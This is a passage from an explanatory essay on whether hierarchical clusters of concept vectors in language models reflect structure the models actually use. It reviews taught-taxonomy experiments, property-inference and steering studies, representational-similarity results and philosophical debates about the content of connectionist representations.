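Suppose, for illustration, that a match has a probability of 0.95 if the model has a dedicated mechanism for hierarchy and 0.90 if it does not, because word statistics usually produce the tree anyway. Seeing a match then raises the odds that the mechanism exists by a factor of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who gave the mechanism a 20 per cent chance before seeing the match should then give it about 21 per cent.

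The same match could still be strong evidence against random vectors. If random vectors had only a 1 per cent chance of producing it, the match would favour the mechanism over random vectors by a factor of 95, and word statistics over random vectors by a factor of 90. A match can therefore have a very small p-value when tested against shuffled trees and still give almost no evidence for the mechanism over word statistics.

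With these numbers, a failed match would be more informative than a successful one. The probabilities of failure are 0.05 and 0.10, so a failure would halve the odds and lower the chance from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. Successful matches in ten models would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.7 if the results were independent, and results from models that learn from similar text are not independent.

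Results that word statistics make less likely would be stronger evidence for a mechanism. If the probability of beating word embeddings on the fine branches were 0.5 with a mechanism and 0.2 without one, that result would multiply the odds of a mechanism by 2.5. These figures are illustrative too, and nobody has measured any of the probabilities for the emotion heatmap.

A small factor barely changes the odds of a mechanism, so it is not evidence that the model ignores the tree. Nava and Wyart write that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results support the first half better than the second, because they show that co-occurrence can produce the geometry but not that nothing else shaped it in Gemma. A model can also use structure that comes from statistics. In Saxe and colleagues' network, the split between animals and plants comes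 entirely from the table of properties, yet the network uses it to predict that canaries and salmon can move.

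## Whether the model uses the tree

If a language model uses its tree, as claim 4 says, a new fact about robins should generalize readily to sparrows, less to salmon and least to oaks. And if researchers change what the bird vectors have in common, the model's answers about robins and sparrows should change together, while its answers about salmon should change less.

Both results could also come from similarity alone. Suppose a model scores a property for a concept by taking the dot product of a property vector w with the concept's vector, and that w starts at zero. One training step on "robins have this property" adds a small multiple η of the robin vector to w. The score for sparrows is then

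w · sparrow = η × (robin · sparrow)

The fact spreads to each concept in proportion to that concept's dot product with "robin". If the similarities happen to fit a tree, the fact will seem to spread along the tree, even though the calculation doesn't use one.

The two explanations lead to different predictions where a dendrogram distorts the distances. On the arousal line, alert is 1.1 from content and 2.5 from frantic, but average linkage put alert in the same branch as frantic. If a model learned something new about being alert, it should extend the fact more readily to content if it relies on similarity, but to frantic if it uses the tree. A convincing test of claim 4 needs pairs like these.

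### Teaching a model a known tree

*Latent Taxonomies*, published in October 2026, tests how facts spread when the researchers control everything the model learns about the concepts. They invented eight entities, such as "bisder" and "ruper", and placed them at the ends of the branches of a tree with three levels of forks. Each fork had two made-up properties that every entity below it inherited. Siblings therefore shared six properties, cousins shared four, and entities from opposite halves of the tree shared two.

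The training sentences stated only which entity had which property, as in "bisder gruffles deakly", and never mentioned these categories. The researchers mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models for 5,000 training steps, and the sentences made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens.

One entity, say bisder, also had an extra property that the text never gave to its sibling, ruper. The six entities outside this pair each had an extra property of their own. The researchers then measured how readily the model gave ruper its sibling's property rather than an outsider's:

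advantage = log p(bisder's property | ruper) − average of log p(an outsider's property | ruper)

An advantage of 0.7 would make bisder's property about twice as likely for ruper as a typical outsider's.

Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B assigned the highest probability to properties that had appeared with an entity in training, a lower probability to its sibling's property, and the lowest to outsiders' properties. The difference between siblings and outsiders disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, so those properties must have produced it, rather than some accident of the invented names.

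A further experiment is closer to claim 4. The researchers trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared properties alone, then listed the extra properties only in the prompt, which left the models' weights unchanged. The models still extended the extra properties more readily to siblings, so they were using something they had already learned about the groups. But when the prompt contained enough examples that implied a different arrangement, the models generalised according to that arrangement instead, and predictions from a heatmap made without that prompt would have been wrong.

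Clustering the entities' vectors from the middle of the network matched the true tree perfectly in OLMo 2 1B, the earlier example of claim 3, and almost perfectly in Pythia 160M. Neither match appeared before training. The researchers' algorithm joins all the groups into pairs at each round, so with eight entities it can return only balanced trees, and the true tree is balanced. There are 105 ways to pair eight entities and three ways to pair the resulting pairs, which gives 315 possible trees, compared with 135,135 if any tree with two-way splits is allowed.

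A perfect match would still happen by chance only 1 time in 315 if every balanced tree were equally likely. But the algorithm produced the balanced shape, and most of the improbability comes from matching the four pairs at the lowest level. Once those are right, a random choice gets the larger branches right a third of the time. The published trees also come from a single run for each model. A separate measurement, averaged over three runs, gives better evidence of nesting and does not depend on a clustering algorithm. It found that the cosine similarity between two entities was higher the deeper in the tree they shared a category.

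The evidence that the models use the larger branches is weaker. The behavioural score compares a sibling with all six outsiders together, though two are cousins and four come from the other half of the tree. A model that had learned only four separate pairs could pass this test. Testing whether the spread of facts depends on distance in the tree would require scoring the cousins and the distant entities separately.

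It is also unclear whether a clearer tree goes with stronger generalisation. With the same amount of new text, the advantage fell as models grew, both from Pythia 70M to 2.8B and from OLMo 2 1B to 7B. The researchers suggest that larger models memorise each fact quickly and so have less need to group the entities, but they show no trees for these larger models. If the tree were just as clear in OLMo 2 7B, a clear tree would be a poor guide to how strongly a model generalises along it.

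After 5,000 steps, the researchers stopped adding the invented sentences, and within a few hundred more steps the models were losing both the facts and the tendency to extend them to siblings. Clustering saved copies of the models from this period would show whether the tree faded at the same rate. Even if it did, the shared properties might have produced the tree and the behaviour separately. To test whether the model's generalisations depend on how the vectors are arranged, researchers would have to change the vectors, which this study did not do.

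### Category membership against similarity

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) used real concepts for which category membership and similarity sometimes conflict. On one measure derived from human judgements, bees are more similar to "bird" (0.92) than penguins are (0.82). A model that relied only on similarity would be more likely to extend a new fact about birds to bees than to penguins.

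They paired 44 categories with their members, making 2,016 pairs, and added as many pairs with non-members. Half of the non-members were the most similar to the category and half were the least similar. They then asked four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. The invented word prevented the models from recalling the answer.

The models' answers matched category membership for 79 to 90 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model and the similarity measure. On average they favoured "yes" for members, even dissimilar ones, and rarely did so for non-members. When the question asked about a different property from the one in the premise, they answered "no" at least 83 per cent of the time, so they were not answering "yes" just because the two nouns were related.

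Similarity also correlated with the probability of "yes", at 0.59 to 0.68 for the measure based on human judgements and 0.26 to 0.42 for one based on text. Some of this correlation comes from membership, because members tend to resemble their category more than non-members do. But similar non-members also got higher probabilities than dissimilar ones. If the models followed a strict tree, penguins would inherit a property of birds as readily as robins do, and bees would not inherit it at all.

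Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activation that encodes the answer to "is B a kind of A?". Their method searches for a set of directions along which it can swap activations between prompts. For example, it runs the model on a prompt about birds and robins and another about birds and orchids, then copies the part of the activation along those directions from the first run into the second. If the directions encode the answer, the model should now output that orchids are daxable.

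The best swaps produced the predicted answer 80 to 90 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Swaps worked best around the last token of the second noun. A search for directions that would make the model answer with arbitrary words did worse, which suggests that the method had found something the model uses rather than trained a new response.

The researchers then tested the same directions only on pairs for which membership and similarity disagree. The success rate fell to 81–85 per cent with the text-based similarity measure and to 63–67 per cent with the measure based on human judgements. The researchers conclude that the models entangle information about membership and similarity. Part of the fall may occur because the models themselves make more mistakes on these pairs, and even a perfect swap would carry those mistakes over.

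This is good causal evidence that the models compute category membership and do not reduce it to similarity. But the experiment tested only one link in a tree at a time. It did not test whether the models apply a fact about animals to robins because robins are birds and birds are animals. The swapped directions also encode an answer about two nouns, not the shared part of many concept vectors.

### Steering with one emotion at a time

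Sofroniew and colleagues changed concept vectors directly. They first measured Claude's preferences among 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Claude chose between every pair, and the researchers turned the choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. They also measured how strongly each activity's description activated each emotion vector. Activation of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and activation of the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74.

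They then steered with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, adding the vector while Claude read half of the activities and leaving the other half unchanged. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would go from choosing an activity over some alternative half the time to choosing it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 per cent with "hostile".

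Across the 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the correlations measured before steering. The researchers picked emotions that covered both positive and negative correlations, so the figure is probably higher than it would be for a random selection. Even so, this is strong evidence that the vectors affect Claude's choices in the direction their names suggest.

It is not evidence for the tree. For a small change, the effect of adding a vector v to the activations is roughly

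effect = g · v

where g is the direction that raises the preference fastest. All 35 effects then depend on how far each vector points along this one direction. A continuous scale from unpleasant to pleasant could produce the whole pattern, with no groups at all. Two emotions with similar vectors would also have similar effects, whatever tree someone drew over them.

Steering with the average of a branch would not help test the branches on this measure. Under the same approximation, the average vector's effect is the average of its members' effects. If "blissful" raised preferences by 212 points and another emotion in its branch raised them by 180, their average would raise them by 196. The same holds for any two emotions, even from different branches. To test the branches, researchers need a behaviour that can show which concepts a change affects.

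### Steering a whole group

Listing animals is one such behaviour. People who name as many animals as they can tend to give several of one kind, such as farm animals, before switching to another. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, gave this task to five open models, which also list animals in runs of one kind. Partway through a run, the researchers added a vector for another kind and checked whether the next animal was of that kind.

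One type of vector was the average of directions that promote the names of the group's members. In Gemma 2 9B, it induced the intended switch up to 68 per cent of the time. The best result came at layer 40 of 42, where a vector that promotes the names of sea animals can do little except make the model say one. A second type used a single related word, such as "water", and worked up to 45 per cent of the time, peaking at layer 32. This second result is better evidence of how the model uses groups, because "water" is not an animal and the model still has to get from that word to a member of the group.

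Leckie and colleagues therefore give evidence that changing how a model represents a group can change how it treats the group's members. But their groups do not form a tree. An alligator counts as both a reptile and a water animal, and the experiment did not require any group to contain another.

The same approach could test nesting in the emotion heatmap. Suppose fear and anger are separate branches within a larger branch of unpleasant emotions. A researcher could give the model a neutral story, add the average vector of the fear branch, and ask what the main character feels. All the fear words should become more likely relative to the anger words. Adding the average vector of the larger branch should make both sets of words more likely without changing their likelihood relative to each other. Park and colleagues required something similar of their vector for "animal".

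The comparison would have to include decoy groups whose members are as similar to each other as those in the real branches but come from different branches, such as "content" and "alert" on the arousal line. If steering with a decoy's average were as selective as steering with a real branch's average, the effects would come from similarity, and the boundaries in the dendrogram would make no difference to the model.

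### Moving one item to another branch

Sakata and colleagues' edit of Tiberias, which moved the city from Israel to Morocco, comes closest to a test of several levels at once. The full experiment also included moves that should leave the higher levels alone. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China should change its country but not its continent, while moving it to France should change both. For places in Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues report these success rates for the continent:

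| Source of the direction used in the edit | Continent should stay the same | Continent should change |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's activations | 0.86–0.87 | 0.35 |
| Linear classifier | 0.77–0.80 | 0.37 |
| Linear map from child to parent | 0.85 | 0.63 |

If the model already had the right answer, an edit that did nothing would pass every test in which the continent should stay the same. That makes the high score for averaged activations unimpressive. The linear map did well on both kinds of test, so its edits were at least partly selective.

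The criterion for a change is lenient, because the new answer only has to become more likely than the old one. In the earlier test of immediate parents, 56 per cent of the edits met it, but the intended parent was the model's top answer in only 31 per cent of cases, up from 1 per cent before the edits.

The results could also be explained without the model working its way up the tree. Every place the researchers used to find the direction for "part of Morocco" is also in Africa, so the direction may contain information about both. Adding it would then change the country and the continent at the same time. The researchers asked about each level in a separate prompt and note that their results do not show a change passing from one level to the next.

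Their edits also changed the position of a single item, not the group. Testing the second prediction of claim 4 would require changing something about Morocco and checking whether the answers about all its cities changed accordingly. A taught taxonomy would suit this test well. Researchers could teach a model that several invented towns belong to an invented region, then edit only the region and ask about the towns.

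### The same behaviour with a different heatmap

Rescaling can change cosines without changing a model's predictions, as with the output vectors discussed earlier. It can also hide a tree that the network uses. Suppose that a small network represents four living things with three numbers each, and that its next layer is linear:

| | Original vector | First number divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| canary | (2, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0) |
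| salmon | (2, −1, 0) | (0.5, −1, 0) |
| oak | (−2, 0, 1) | (−0.5, 0, 1) |
| rose | (−2, 0, −1) | (−0.5, 0, −1) |

In the original vectors, canary and salmon have a cosine of 0.6, while canary and oak have a cosine of −0.8, so clustering separates animals from plants. If we divide the first coordinate of every vector by four and multiply the next layer's weights on that coordinate by four, the network's outputs stay the same. But the cosine is now −0.6 for canary and salmon and −0.2 for canary and oak, so clustering would pair each animal with a plant.

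A heatmap can also show a tree that the network doesn't use. If the next layer reads only the last two numbers of each original vector, the network can still distinguish all four things, because each has a different pair. The heatmap shows the same clean tree because the vectors haven't changed, but the first number, which separates animals from plants, has no effect on the output.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every set of weights that solves a task with the lowest possible error in linear networks with two layers of weights. Without further restrictions, the similarities among the hidden vectors can be almost anything. In one example, a network places its items correctly in a hierarchy while its hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant.

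They also explain why the similarities in real networks may be less arbitrary. Among all the solutions, those that keep the hidden activity and the output weights as small as possible share one fixed table of similarities, which shows the hierarchy in the hierarchy example. These solutions are also the least affected by random errors in the weights. Robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not fix the similarities in this way, since networks with arbitrary similarities can have both.

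Training from small initial weights tends to favour such economical solutions. When Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network this way to recognise handwritten digits, images of the same digit had similar hidden vectors. They could still reshape the network's activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training image. The tendency towards economical solutions is therefore a reason to expect some link between a language model's similarities and its behaviour, but these results do not show how close that link is in a large model.

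*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) at first seems to conflict with this conclusion. It proves that if two sets of representations contain the same information about the input, they are equally useful for every task that depends only on the input. It also compares 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. When each layer's activations could reproduce the other's almost perfectly, either layer could nearly always replace the other with little loss of accuracy. Many pairs that could not reproduce each other were also interchangeable, so similarity was nearly always sufficient for interchangeability but not necessary.

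The two findings don't conflict, because they rely on different meanings of "function". Almudévar and Ortega mean what a suitable readout could extract from a representation, while Braun and colleagues mean what the network's own later layers compute. In the example of the four living things, one network's readout uses all three numbers and another's ignores the first, which separates animals from plants. Both networks have identical vectors, so their representations are equivalent by Almudévar and Ortega's definition, even though only one network uses the split between animals and plants. Almudévar and Ortega also compare whole networks rather than concepts inside one, and they did not test transformers.

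A language model can encode information without using it, as Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) found in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. They studied vectors that carry what a model has picked up from examples in its prompt. The vectors encoded how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and editing this value changed the structures the model preferred. The same vectors also encoded an error signal that could have helped the model learn from the examples, but they found that this signal had no causal effect on the model's output.

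### Whether a cluster carries meaning

Philosophers debated a related question about much smaller networks. Paul Churchland proposed that an activation gets its meaning from its position relative to the network's other activations. An activation close to those for sparrows and robins, and far from those for hammers, would mean some kind of bird. If he is right, a concept heatmap is nearly a table of meanings.

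Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions in two networks are comparable only if the axes of both spaces stand for the same things, and that the theory had not explained what makes an axis stand for anything. They also argued that a position would reflect incidental beliefs along with meaning. Two people can mean the same thing by "dog" even if one thinks all dogs bite.

In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell addressed the problem of axes by comparing the distances between activations in each network, which does not require the networks' axes to match. Networks that had learned the same categories had similar patterns of distances, even when they used different input codes and different numbers of hidden units. Townsend (2023) extended this method to compare rival accounts of how networks represent things, including one based on clusters and one based on a resemblance between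 the network's structure and the world's.

The distance method shows that two networks arrange their activations similarly, but not what those activations represent. Sakata and colleagues found that hierarchies of places and of organisms have similar shapes inside a model. If shape alone determined meaning, it would be hard to explain why one set of vectors represents places and the other organisms. What the vectors represent must also depend on the inputs that produce them or the behaviour they lead to.

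Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, proposes that in some networks the vehicles of content are clusters of hidden activations. *What the hell is a representation anyway*, an essay that applies the distinction between vehicle and content to AI, illustrates it with a map, where the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content. A network that has learned to classify examples can also classify new ones correctly, because their activations fall into the same clusters and the later layers process all activations in a cluster alike. On Shea's account, the clusters have content because they help to explain this success.

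A sceptic could object that the later layers respond to each activation's exact position and the cluster is only a convenient summary for the researcher. Shea can answer that a list of positions would not explain why so many different inputs get the same correct output. That answer works only if the later layers treat the members of a cluster alike.

The argument does not apply directly to a dendrogram. Shea's clusters contain activations for individual inputs, so the activations for many frightened characters might form a cluster that represents fear. The branches of a concept heatmap instead group averages, such as the average activations for "afraid" and "nervous". By Shea's standard, a branch would have content of its own only if the later layers processed its members alike in some way that helped the model succeed.

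Researchers could look for this by moving an activation in small steps from one concept to another and recording the output. On the arousal line, the branches divide between content and alert. If the model's behaviour changed abruptly at that point and little on either side, that would suggest that it treats the two branches as distinct categories. If the behaviour changed steadily from calm to frantic, the boundary would exist only in the dendrogram.
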